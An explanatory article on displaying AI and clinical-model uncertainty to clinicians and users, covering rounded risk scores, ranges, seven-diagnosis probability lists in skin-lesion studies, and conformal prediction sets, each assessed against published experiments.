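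FORRT's online record of repeated experiments lists one replication, from 2023, of *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*. It supported the main effect but not an interaction that the original study had reported. The explanation for the effect is more doubtful. It requires people to move step by step from an anchor in one direction, but in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence that they do.

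Experts may react differently from amateurs to very precise numbers. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* describes five experiments with 1,320 people negotiating over houses, jewellery, cars and jobs. The more precise the opening offer, the more it pulled amateurs towards it. This worked on experts only up to a point. Beyond that, they took the extra digits as a sign of incompetence unless the other side gave a good reason for them. A doctor might similarly dismiss 5.05399% but accept 9.6%. That is a guess, because the experiments tested negotiation, and a doctor reading a calculator's output isn't negotiating.

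### Rounding near the threshold

Rounding is the simplest remedy, but it can hide which side of the guideline's threshold a patient is on. Both 9.6% and 10.4% round to 10%, and the guideline treats them differently. A doctor who applies the rule to the rounded number will prescribe a statin to the patient at 9.6%, who doesn't qualify. Witteman and colleagues recommend whole numbers in general but accept one decimal where it is necessary to show a difference between numbers.

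The program can compare the unrounded risk with the threshold and still display a rounded number, as in "about 10%, just below the treatment threshold". Doctors would then treat identical patients alike without needing to see the decimal.

Crossing a threshold, which rounding can hide, also means less than it seems to. Among women whom the QRISK2 version put just below 10%, 29% were above it under the fullest model, and among those it put just above, 57% were below under the fullest model. The method of calculation can also change which side of a threshold a person falls on. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The model's equation gives 5.1%. Averaging over the refitted versions of the model, which they consider more accurate, gives 4.7%, so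 he wouldn't have the biopsy.

A small error near the threshold also does little harm, provided the threshold is where the benefits and drawbacks of treatment balance. Suppose that a statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, and that its drawbacks cancel out this benefit at a risk of 10%. Treating 1,000 people whose risk is really 9.6% then does net harm equivalent to one extra heart attack or stroke (a quarter of 0.4% of 1,000). Failing to treat 1,000 people whose risk is really 16% does harm equivalent to 15. A decimal place helps only with the first mistake. To avoid the second, the doctor needs more information about the patient, such as a measured cholesterol level where the calculator has used an average.

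### Ranges and the evidence behind them

A calculator can also show a range around the risk. In an example from Riley and colleagues' 2025 paper, CRASH, a tool for patients with head injuries, gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval shows how uncertain the estimate is, although its limits hardly need a decimal place.

A range is especially useful when there is a threshold, because it can show whether the uncertainty affects the decision. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* describes a model with a threshold of 8%. For a child with a predicted risk of 20%, the refitted models gave 10% to 30%, so the child is high-risk across the whole range. A display could also give the share of refitted models that put the patient on the other side of the threshold. In a 2023 paper, Riley and colleagues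 built a heart-attack model on only 500 patients and used a threshold of 10%. For some people with a predicted risk of 20%, 15–20% of the refitted models gave a risk below that threshold.

Experiments have found no clear gain or loss in trust from showing risk as a range. Witteman and colleagues summarise two studies of cancer risk by Han and colleagues. In interviews and discussions, people seemed to find a range such as 5–13% more credible than a single 9%. In a later experiment, credibility didn't differ overall, but a range given in text made the risk seem larger. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, a review, cites one study in which people recalled their breast cancer risk equally well from a single number, a range or both. In another study in the review, however, 71% of the people who correctly recalled their risk believed that their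 real risk was higher.

Riley and colleagues want the uncertainty to be available to doctors and to patients who ask for it, but don't recommend showing it to every patient. Even a single risk is hard to understand, and a range adds further uncertainty. The patients they consulted mostly wanted to know about the uncertainty. One person, recalling a consultant's "70% chance of survival", wondered how reliable that figure could have been and whether knowing its range might have changed the treatment.

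The more serious difficulty is choosing which range to show. The usual 95% interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients. For a woman whose predicted risk is 9–10%, it would be about 9.1–9.9%, while defensible models put such women anywhere from about 4% to 16%. Printing the narrow interval would still be falsely precise, and it might be more convincing than the bare number because it looks like an admission of doubt. Developers can also make predictions steadier by averaging many refitted models, a method *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) discusses, but this too deals mainly with uncertainty from limited data.

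Nobody can put an exact figure on the remaining doubt, because it depends on unbuilt models and unrecorded facts, but a calculator can describe it in words. For the patient at 9.6%, it might display: "About 10 in 100 people with these risk factors have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. This estimate comes from patient records from 1998 to 2015, and rates have fallen since. It uses an average cholesterol level because the record has no measurement." From this message, unlike from a range, the doctor can see that the next step is to order a cholesterol test. But the message is much longer than "9.6%", and a doctor with ten minutes for each patient may not read it.

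## Skin lesions: seven probabilities against one

Suppose two patients each have a dark spot on the back, and a skin classifier displays "naevus, 48%" for both. The probabilities behind the two displays could look like this:

| Diagnosis | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 48% | 48% |
| Melanoma | 44% | 13% |
| Benign keratosis | 8% | 13% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0% | 13% |
| Dermatofibroma | 0% | 13% |
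| **Margin** | 4 points | 35 points |

For Patient A, the choice is almost entirely between an ordinary mole (naevus) and a melanoma. The doctor can look for the signs that separate the two, and a 44% risk of melanoma is usually reason enough to remove the spot. For Patient B, one diagnosis is the most likely, but there is no clear second. The risk of cancer is still 26% (melanoma and basal cell carcinoma together), so the doctor can't dismiss the spot. But because the doubt is spread over four diagnoses, a sharper photograph or a colleague's opinion may help more than a search for signs of one disease. From "48%" alone, the doctor learns only that the naevus label is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

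### What the margin adds to the top score

The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. With only two labels, it simplifies to $|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the probability of either label (*Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom*, 2026). A reader who sees one probability can therefore work out the margin, so listing both adds nothing.

With seven labels, the top score alone doesn't determine the margin between the first and second labels. If the top score is 48%, the other six labels share 52%, so the runner-up can have from about 9% to 48%, and the margin can be from zero to 39 points. If the top score is 84%, the others share only 16%, and the margin must be between 68 and 81 points. The other six probabilities therefore matter most when the top score is moderate.

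A small margin is only one kind of doubt. Another common measure, entropy, depends on the whole list:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The value $e^H$ can be read as the number of equally likely diagnoses that would leave the same amount of doubt. It is 2.5 for Patient A and 4.1 for Patient B. Patient B is therefore the more doubtful case by entropy, although Patient A is by the margin. Neither measure accounts for the danger of a wrong diagnosis. If Patient A's 44% belonged to benign keratosis instead of melanoma, the margin and the entropy would stay the same, but a mistake would hardly matter.

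The probabilities also have to be accurate enough to compare. If each could be off by 5 points, a 4-point margin doesn't establish which diagnosis is more likely.

People's sense of certainty also seems to depend on the second most likely outcome. In *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, Windschitl and Wells found that people compare an outcome mainly with its strongest rival. By this account, someone holding 48 of 100 raffle tickets would feel more confident against four rivals with 13 each than against two with 44 and 8, even though the chance of winning is the same. *The influence of alternative outcomes on gut-level perceptions of certainty* (2001) replicated the effect in three experiments. A doctor might therefore feel surer of "naevus" for Patient B, although the probability of a naevus is 48% for both patients.

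Long lists may have a similar side effect. In Windschitl's *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, six experiments on trivia questions and chance events found that adding implausible alternatives often made the leading one seem more likely. Rows close to 0% could likewise make the top diagnosis seem more likely. The effect didn't appear reliably when people gave likelihood as a number, so printed percentages might prevent it, but these experiments don't settle that.

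A single label can hide which diagnosis is most likely. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* describes a system that might give a lesion a 95% probability of being a naevus and a 5% probability of being a melanoma, and still report "melanoma" to avoid missing a cancer. This practice may partly explain why the system's label matched the laboratory diagnosis in only 28.6% of cases. A dermatologist who saw both percentages would understand that the label meant "rule out melanoma".

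### Four kinds of help for 302 raters

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) compared a list of probabilities with other displays. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries through the International Society of Dermoscopy. The group included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners.

Raters worked through batches of 28 magnified skin images, four for each of the seven diagnoses in the HAM10000 dataset. They chose a diagnosis for each image, saw one of four kinds of support, and chose again. The AI was a neural network trained on HAM10000. Nearly all the raters used every kind of support, so differences between groups of raters can't explain the results.

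| Support | What the rater saw | Average time per answer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven AI probabilities | A probability for each diagnosis | 4.6 seconds | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| AI probability of malignancy | One percentage | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
| Similar images | The four closest images for each diagnosis | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |
| Crowd frequencies | How often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | Improved |

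The gain of 13.3 points from the seven AI probabilities is well established (95% interval, 11.5 to 15.2). The similar images took more than three times as long to use, and raters opened fewer of them as they went on. The crowd frequencies, which came from 511 people who had judged the images in an earlier study, also helped. This suggests that the benefit came from having figures for all seven diagnoses, whether a machine or people supplied them.

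However, raters could have done just as well by always accepting the network's first choice. The network correctly identified an average of 77.7% of the images of each diagnosis, and the batches contained equal numbers of each, so this strategy would have given about 77.7% correct. Raters with the list reached 77.0%. They must have corrected some of the network's mistakes and rejected about as many of its right answers. Because no group saw the top diagnosis without the other six, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from the rest of the list.

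Combining opinions by arithmetic did better. On 600 of the images, single raters were right 64.8% of the time on average, the most common answer among three to five raters 73.7%, and the network 76.9%. When Tschandl and colleagues averaged the network's probabilities with the share of raters choosing each diagnosis, accuracy rose to 81.0%. The raters' answers therefore contained information that the network lacked, even though individual raters with the list on the screen didn't manage to add it.

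### Which rows changed people's minds

Raters who changed their diagnosis almost always moved to the network's first choice. Raters switched more often when the network gave that choice a much higher probability than their own. Those who kept a different diagnosis had mostly picked the network's second or third choice.

For Patient A, a rater who had chosen melanoma would see that it was only 4 points behind naevus, and could reasonably trust their own judgement. A rater who had chosen benign keratosis would see a gap of 40 points. If the display showed only "naevus, 48%", both would see that their diagnosis differed from the model's, but they couldn't tell which of their diagnoses had the higher probability.

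The pattern suggests that raters used the lower rows but doesn't prove it. The network's second-ranked diagnosis often fits the image fairly well, so a rater may have had good reasons to keep it even without seeing those rows. A firmer test would be to hide the lower rows from some raters at random.

The least experienced raters changed their diagnosis in 26.0% of cases and the most experienced in 14.7%. Benefit also fell with experience, though the correlation was weak (−0.18). Experts' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when they were unsure of their first diagnosis and fell by 0.7 points when they were confident. When experts disagreed with the network's first choice, they deferred to it 53.9% of the time if unsure and 29.8% if confident. The least experienced raters tended to defer even when confident.

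Tschandl and colleagues conclude that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it, but their data support this only weakly. Only 15 raters had more than ten years' experience, and the interval around their result runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 5. The researchers also did not ask raters how confident they were. They counted an answer as confident if it came faster than that person's average, so the "confident" cases probably included many easy images, on which no display could have helped much.

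The largest gain, 31.5 points, was for actinic keratoses and early carcinomas confined to the skin's outer layer. Actinic keratoses come from years of sun, which also damages the skin around them. The network seems to have used this surrounding damage, while people tend to look only at the spot. The researchers taught 189 medical students to look for it, and the students' accuracy on such lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3% without AI. So the display was most useful where the network and the raters made different mistakes, as with Ben in the earlier example, and some of that advantage may disappear as doctors learn the clues the network uses.

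### Moving the probabilities to a wrong diagnosis

In a further experiment with 155 raters, Tschandl and colleagues took lists in which the network's first choice was correct and rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The median rater's accuracy rose by 9.5% with unaltered lists and fell by 6.3% with altered ones. Raters at every level of experience were susceptible, including those with more than ten years.

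This was a harsher test than most real errors. A network's wrong answers usually have lower scores than its right ones, which gives an attentive reader some warning. Here, the screen showed the wrong diagnosis with a score that the network had given to a correct one. If the network had correctly given melanoma 90%, the screen might show 90% for dermatofibroma and almost nothing for melanoma. A rater who had chosen melanoma would then see neither a small margin nor a strong second place that could justify keeping it. An out-of-distribution case can produce a similar display, because the network's score may be unjustifiably high.

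Even so, raters resisted most of the bad advice. If they had always followed the top row, they would have got every sabotaged image wrong, a far larger loss than 6.3%. Taking the two medians at face value, about 60% of the lists would have to be sabotaged before the harm outweighed the benefit. That figure is very rough, and it is reassuring only if failures are scattered. If a clinic bought a new camera that the network couldn't handle, most of its lists might be wrong for weeks.

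*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study in which accuracy fell further than in the skin study. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category on a standard scale of suspicion, supposedly suggested by an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The tasks differ too much to attribute the smaller loss in the skin study to its list of probabilities. But in both studies, wrong suggestions misled experienced doctors too.

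### One number for a different question

In the main experiment, raters had to choose among seven diagnoses, but the single percentage gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant. The experiment therefore doesn't show by itself that seven probabilities are better than one. Three of the seven diagnoses counted as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and the group of actinic keratoses and early carcinomas. "84% malignant" would not help a rater decide between melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, because it fits both equally well.

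Raters did respond to the number, tending to switch to a malignant diagnosis once the probability of malignancy passed about 17%, although they weren't instructed to use so low a threshold. If 100 lesions each have a well-calibrated malignancy score of 20%, someone who calls them all malignant catches 20 cancers and mislabels 80 harmless spots. This would count as 80 errors in the experiment, but a clinic deciding whom to examine more closely might consider it sensible caution. So the number may have improved some decisions in a way the accuracy figure couldn't measure.

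Tschandl and colleagues tried the 17% threshold as a filter on photographs that 93 people at high risk of skin cancer had taken of their own spots. It flagged 95.2% of the patients who had cancer and cleared 59.2% of those who didn't. The sample contained no melanomas, so the result only weakly supports using such a filter. But a single probability of malignancy suits yes-or-no decisions like this one, and Tschandl and colleagues suggest using it for decisions such as whether to take a biopsy.

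For that decision, a list could even be worse. Suppose the probabilities are 40% for naevus, 25% for melanoma, 20% for basal cell carcinoma and 15% for actinic keratosis. The top diagnosis is harmless, but the three malignant ones add up to 60%. A doctor who reads only the first row could send the patient home, while "60% malignant" would make the danger obvious.

The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* accurately reports that the benefit of AI in the study varied with experience and with how the advice was presented, but the content of the advice changed along with its presentation. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a display should match the decision the doctor has to make, and much weaker evidence that lists are better in themselves. To test lists fairly, researchers would have to show some raters "naevus, 48%" and others the full list from the same network, and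 set both groups the same diagnostic task. Experiments on everyday photographs have come closer to this. In dermatology, Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, reviewed 12 studies and found that only Tschandl and colleagues had compared different forms of AI output.

### Melanoma or naevus, with one score

A single score can help when it gives dermatologists the information they need. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) asked 12 German dermatologists to classify 100 images each as melanoma or naevus. The dermatologists later reclassified the same images after seeing their earlier answer, the AI's label and its confidence. All 12 improved, and average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, mainly because they recognised 74.6% of the melanomas instead of 59.4%. The AI alone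 was right 81.9% of the time.

Not all of the changes were improvements. The table shows what happened in each combination of right and wrong answers.

| First answers | Share of cases | AI's average displayed confidence | Dermatologists switched | Dermatologists' own confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 74.5% | 0% | 67.9% → 80.3% |
| AI right, dermatologist wrong | 27% | 65.4% | 46% | 60.8% → 46.0% |
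| AI wrong, dermatologist right | 10% | 32.9% | 39% | 63.2% → 47.9% |
| Both wrong | 8% | 35.8% | 1% | 62.3% → 69.8% |

When dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer 39% of the time. With only about ten cases for each of 12 people, the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 56%. They switched almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, although its displayed confidence was half as high when it was wrong. They did take some notice of the displayed confidence, which in disagreements averaged 63.3% when they switched and 53.7% when they didn't. They also became more confident when the AI agreed with their wrong answer, despite its low score.

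The score was probably part of the problem. With two labels, the more likely one must have a probability of at least 50%, so an average of 32.9% can't be the usual confidence score, which is the probability of the predicted label. Maron and colleagues had converted the AI's output to a scale from 0% to 100%. If they stretched it evenly, so that 50% became 0%, the displayed number was the difference between the two labels' probabilities, and the predicted label's probability was halfway between that number and 100%. The AI's average displayed confidence of 65.0% would then correspond to a probability of 82.5%, close to its accuracy of 81.9%.

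On that reading, a displayed confidence of 32.9% stood for a probability of about 66% that the AI's label was correct. That made the AI about as reliable as the average dermatologist in the study, so switching to its label some of the time was reasonable. A dermatologist who took the 32.9% literally would have concluded that the label was probably wrong and that switching to it made no sense. The participants had read that the AI was about 80% accurate overall, which may be why many of them followed it despite the low number.

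The study had no group that saw the label without the score, so it doesn't show what the score contributed. The participants were also co-authors of the paper. Their improvement probably didn't come from simply looking at the images again, because they almost never changed an answer that the AI agreed with.

Of the switches, 72% were from naevus to melanoma, so these dermatologists, like the raters who used a 17% threshold, were more willing to add a suspicion of cancer than to drop one. The studies that Krakowski and colleagues combined show a similar tendency. In five studies that asked only whether a lesion was malignant, AI help raised the share of cancers that clinicians recognised from 73.0% to 84.2%, while the share of harmless lesions they recognised hardly changed (78.4% to 79.6%). In five that asked for the most likely diagnosis, both shares rose, from 73.3% to 81.2% for cancers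 and from 81.4% to 88.8% for harmless lesions. The two groups of studies also differed in their images, participants and displays, so the type of question may not explain the different results.

### The same list from a newer model

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, repeated the successful part of the 2020 experiment with PanDerm, a model trained on more than two million skin images. They used the same online platform, test images and seven diagnoses, and showed the probabilities as both bars and numbers. The 41 participants made each of 1,660 diagnoses first without the model's help and then with it.

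| Participants | Number | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 11 | 17 points |
| Medium skill | 21 | 12 points |
| High skill | 9 | 6 points |

Overall accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, and accuracy on melanomas rose from 69% to 83%. Yan and colleagues grouped participants by their results on introductory exercises, which are a better guide to skill than years of practice. The most skilled group also improved, but it had only nine people, so the evidence for this is modest (p = 0.039).

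PanDerm alone was right 81% of the time, so participants were again about as accurate as they would have been by copying the top row. Yan and colleagues attribute this to clinicians following the model's advice selectively rather than blindly. But selectivity improves on the model only if clinicians reject its wrong answers more often than they overrule its right ones, and here they didn't. Yan and colleagues report no comparison with a single score and no test with false probabilities, so their experiment confirms that the list helps, but not that it helps more than the top row alone would.

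In a second experiment, 37 doctors and other health workers diagnosed photographs covering 128 skin conditions and then saw PanDerm's three most likely diagnoses. On a four-point scale, the average rating of their top diagnosis rose from 2.83 to 3.08, while PanDerm alone scored 3.6. Participants without dermatology training changed 28.6% of their diagnoses, and those with it changed 12.9%. This time participants missed much of the possible benefit. Perhaps three names without convincing numbers were easier to dismiss, or perhaps people are more reluctant to accept an unfamiliar diagnosis from a list of 128 than a familiar one from a list of seven.

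All these experiments used preselected images of lesions with known diagnoses, a limitation that *Man, Machine, or Both?* stresses. Tschandl and colleagues came somewhat closer to clinical practice in a small test in which 11 doctors saw the seven AI probabilities while unknowingly reassessing 79 lesions from patients they had once treated. For harmless lesions, they changed "excise" to "monitor" in 7 of 45 decisions, and the number of cancers wrongly left in place did not increase. Their diagnoses were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 55.6% when they had first seen the patients. However, the doctors did not also reassess the lesions without the AI, and their decisions about old photographs put no one at risk, unlike decisions about current patients.

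## Image labelling: one label, ten labels or a prediction set

The seven probabilities that helped raters assess skin lesions fit on one small screen. Some image classifiers choose among 1,000 labels, which is too many to read, so the developer has to decide how many to show. A top-k display always shows the same number of labels, while a prediction set shows fewer when the model's confidence is high and more when it is low.

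### Building a set from 19 cases

The usual way to build such sets is split conformal prediction. It needs a trained model and some labelled cases that the developer kept out of training (the calibration cases). Suppose a developer has 19 skin images with confirmed diagnoses and wants sets that contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time. There are three steps:

1. Give each calibration case a score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to its true label. If the model gave the true diagnosis 95%, the score is 0.05. If it gave the true diagnosis only 12%, the score is 0.88.
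2. Sort the 19 scores and take the 18th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new image, work out the same score for every possible diagnosis, and put each diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold into the set.

The general rule for step 2 is to take the $k$-th smallest score, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here $n$ is the number of calibration cases, $\alpha$ is the error rate the developer accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 cases and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18.

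If the 18th smallest score is 0.88, a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 12% to enter the set. These are the sets for the three invented patients from earlier sections:

| Model's probabilities | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| Melanoma 84%, naevus 11%, benign keratosis 4% | Melanoma |
| Naevus 48%, melanoma 44%, benign keratosis 8% | Naevus, melanoma |
| Naevus 48%, four other diagnoses 13% each | All five diagnoses |

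The 18th score gives 90% if the new image comes from the same source as the other 19. The score of its true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are put in order. In 18 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold, so the set includes the true diagnosis. A rate of 99% would require the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so every set would have to contain all the diagnoses. The developer would need at least 99 calibration cases to avoid this.

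This argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. An overconfident network gives the true label a tiny probability when its prediction is wrong, which raises the threshold and lets more labels into every set. The larger sets still contain the true label as often as the developer intended.

### What the 90% covers

The share of sets that contain the true label is called coverage. Conformal prediction guarantees that

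$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $X$ is a new case, $C(X)$ is its set and $Y$ is its true label. This is an average over new cases and over all the calibration samples that the developer could have drawn. With only 19 calibration cases, the sample matters a great deal, and the real coverage could easily be anywhere from 74% to 99%. With 1,000 cases, it would probably be between 88% and 92%.

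The guarantee does not apply to one patient's set. In the first row of the table, the set contains only melanoma, which the model gives 84%. If that score is well calibrated, it is a better estimate of the patient's chance of melanoma than the 90% a doctor might infer from the set. As with calibration, a good average can hide poor coverage in one group. Overall coverage is 90% if the sets contain the true diagnosis for 855 of 900 patients with common conditions but only 45 of 100 with rare ones.

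Hullman and colleagues warn that applied papers sometimes present the coverage guarantee as if it applied to each individual. They compare this to the common misreading of a 95% confidence interval. For example, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that a 95% set containing diseases B and D means the patient has one of the two with 95% probability. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung cancer study, recommends sets to convey how much confidence a prediction warrants "for the individual patient". No method can guarantee coverage for nearly every individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. Developers can aim for 90% coverage within chosen groups, but this takes more data.

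The guarantee also fails when new cases differ from the calibration cases, because their scores are no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, measured how far coverage fell for everyday photographs with 1,000 possible labels. They used 25,000 ordinary photos to build sets with a target coverage of 95%, then distorted other photos as severely as their software allowed.

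| Photos | Top label correct | True label among top ten | True label in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 98% | 96% |
| Defocus blur | 52% | 81% | 91% |
| Snow | 51% | 79% | 86% |
| Frost | 43% | 70% | 76% |
| Zoom blur | 38% | 66% | 73% |
| Glass blur | 29% | 55% | 72% |

Coverage fell well below 95%, but the prediction sets still included the true label more often than the ten most likely labels did, because the sets became much longer. For photos that were hard for the network, their median length rose from 15 labels to between 41 and 63.

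The sets grew partly because of the scoring method, a variant called RAPS. Instead of looking at each label's probability alone, it works down the ranked list and includes label $y$ if

$$\rho(y) + u\,p_y + \lambda \max(0,\, r(y) - r_0) \le \hat{q}$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the total probability of the labels ranked above $y$, $p_y$ is the probability of $y$, $r(y)$ is its rank, and $\hat{q}$ is the threshold from the calibration cases. The random number $u$, between 0 and 1, keeps coverage close to the target. The last term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each place below rank $r_0$, to keep the sets short. When a photo is blurred, the network spreads its probability over many labels, so more labels are needed to reach the threshold.

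### Four displays for 1,000 labels

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the sets helped people. They recruited 600 participants online and analysed the answers of 599. Each labelled 16 photos, 4 ordinary and 12 distorted, and earned 25 cents for each correct label on top of a $4 fee. There were four groups of about 150:

- no AI
- the network's top label with its score
- its ten likeliest labels with their scores
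- a prediction set, in order of the network's confidence but without scores

Everyone could also search the full list of 1,000 labels, so nobody had to choose from the network's suggestions.

| Photos | No AI | One label | Ten labels | Set | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| Distorted | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% | 52% |

For these photos, all three AI displays raised accuracy by at least 20 points, and the choice among them made a difference of at most 4 points.

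The differences were larger for some kinds of photo. The researchers called a photo easy if the network gave its true label a probability of at least about 49%, and hard otherwise. They also separated photos with short prediction sets from those with long ones. The table shows their accuracy estimates for four kinds of photo.

| Photos | Labels in the average set | One label | Ten labels | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
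| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Distorted, easy | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Prediction sets did not help more than the other displays on easy photos, whether ordinary or distorted. Their clearest advantage over the other displays was on hard, distorted photos. When the sets for those photos were long, people using them did about as well as people without AI, who were right 52% of the time, while the single label and the list of ten made people less accurate than they would have been alone. When the sets were shorter, they helped people do better than those without AI, who were right only 24% of the time.

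Set length mattered most for ordinary photos that were hard for the network. People were 74% accurate when the sets had 8 labels on average and 53% accurate when they had about 52. These photos probably also differed in how hard they were for people, so length may not account for the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that long sets took too much effort to read. When people with sets chose a wrong label, the right one was in the set 60% of the time.

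The way the researchers defined difficulty explains much of the pattern. They used the correct label to class each photo as easy or hard, and a user doesn't know that label. The network's top label was correct on all the easy photos in the experiment, so extra labels could only distract. On the 20 hard, distorted photos, a single label could hardly have helped, because the top label was correct only once. The list of ten contained the correct label 8 times, and the prediction set contained it 18 times. One label will therefore look best in a clinic where most cases are like the easy photos, and a set will look best where most are like the hard ones.

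The choice of photos also favoured the prediction sets. They contained the true label for 90% of the hard, distorted photos that the researchers selected. Over all distorted photos, their coverage was only 72% to 91%, depending on the distortion. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether long sets would still help if they missed the true label more often.

People shown sets, however, saw no percentages. For easy, distorted photos with shorter sets, the sets averaged 5 labels and the list had 10, and both displays always contained the true label. People still did somewhat better with the list. The researchers suggest that its percentages made the right label easier to find. This evidence is indirect, because the displays also differed in length, but it suggests that people do worse without percentages when the percentages are reliable.

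Longer displays may also discourage people from looking elsewhere. On ordinary photos, 95% of participants who saw ten labels and 90% of those who saw prediction sets took every answer from the display, compared with 39% of those who saw a single label. This is mostly sensible, since a longer list is more likely to include the right answer. But even with distorted photos, 48% of participants who saw prediction sets never chose a label outside them.

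Participants were willing to pay between $1.70 and $1.84 to use their display again, although it had raised their earnings by only 86 to 98 cents. The gain was largest with prediction sets, but the people who used them did not value them more highly.

### Three tasks on which sets did better than lists

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave 450 people one of three tasks:

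- naming an object photographed from an awkward angle and visible for only 0.22 seconds (20 labels)
- identifying the emotion in an online comment (10 labels)
- classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence, for instance as a politician or a sports team (20 labels)

For each task, 50 people worked without the model's help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a prediction set. Neither display showed the model's scores or ranking. The researchers set the target rate so that the sets and the three-label lists would contain the true label about equally often, and told participants the rate. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 50 or 100 more and saw the correct answer each time.

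| Task | Model's top label correct | List of three contained the true label | Set contained the true label | Labels in the average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83% | 95% | 94% | 1.7 |
| Emotions | 67% | 94% | 92% | 2.5 |
| Names | 91% | 98% | 98% | 1.8 |

People were more accurate with sets than with lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists. The evidence was strong for names and moderate for the other two tasks, where the p-values of 0.01 and 0.02 came from one-sided tests for a difference in favour of sets. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared three times with different people and materials.

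Sets helped most when they contained a single label. Suppose the model gives one emotion a probability of 97% and two others 2% and 1%. The list shows all three names as if they were equally likely, so the participant has to work out which one the model rated highest. The set shows only that one, which also indicates that the model's confidence is high.

A further test on the emotion task supports this explanation. It used different settings that raised the average set size from 2.5 labels to 2.8, with the same target coverage. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets had a single label. For sets of the same length, people did about equally well with either setting.

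### Why the two experiments disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the lists were different. Participants in the experiment with 1,000 labels saw the top ten in order with a percentage beside each, so they could tell a confident prediction from a doubtful one without a prediction set. In the three-task experiment, only the group with sets had any sign of the model's confidence. Cresswell and colleagues therefore show that varying the length of a list is better than giving no sign of confidence, but not that it is better than printing the probabilities.

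The number of possible labels also matters. With 10 or 20 to choose from, these sets contained about two labels on average. With 1,000, a photo that is hard to classify could produce a set of 90. *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings*, an MIT EECS report on research into this problem, describes conformal sets as often "far too large to be useful".

The choice of cases probably added to the difference. Cresswell and colleagues drew their cases at random within each label. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many photos with long sets, although about 56% of the ordinary photos available to them had sets of at most one label. Sets would therefore seem less burdensome to someone labelling ordinary photos than they did in the experiment, but a set with one label is the same as a top-1 display without a score.

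Even where the sets helped, people were sometimes less accurate than the model alone. On the emotion task, the model's top label was correct 67% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than the answers of people who used its sets. The model alone also did better on the name task. A display that marked the top label might have narrowed this gap. People beat the model only on the object task, and they did so even without its help.

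Prediction sets helped people overall on the object task, but for objects that the model often got wrong, such as batteries and blankets, people with sets tended to do worse than people working alone. Coverage is an average over all labels, so a good overall rate did not prevent these errors.

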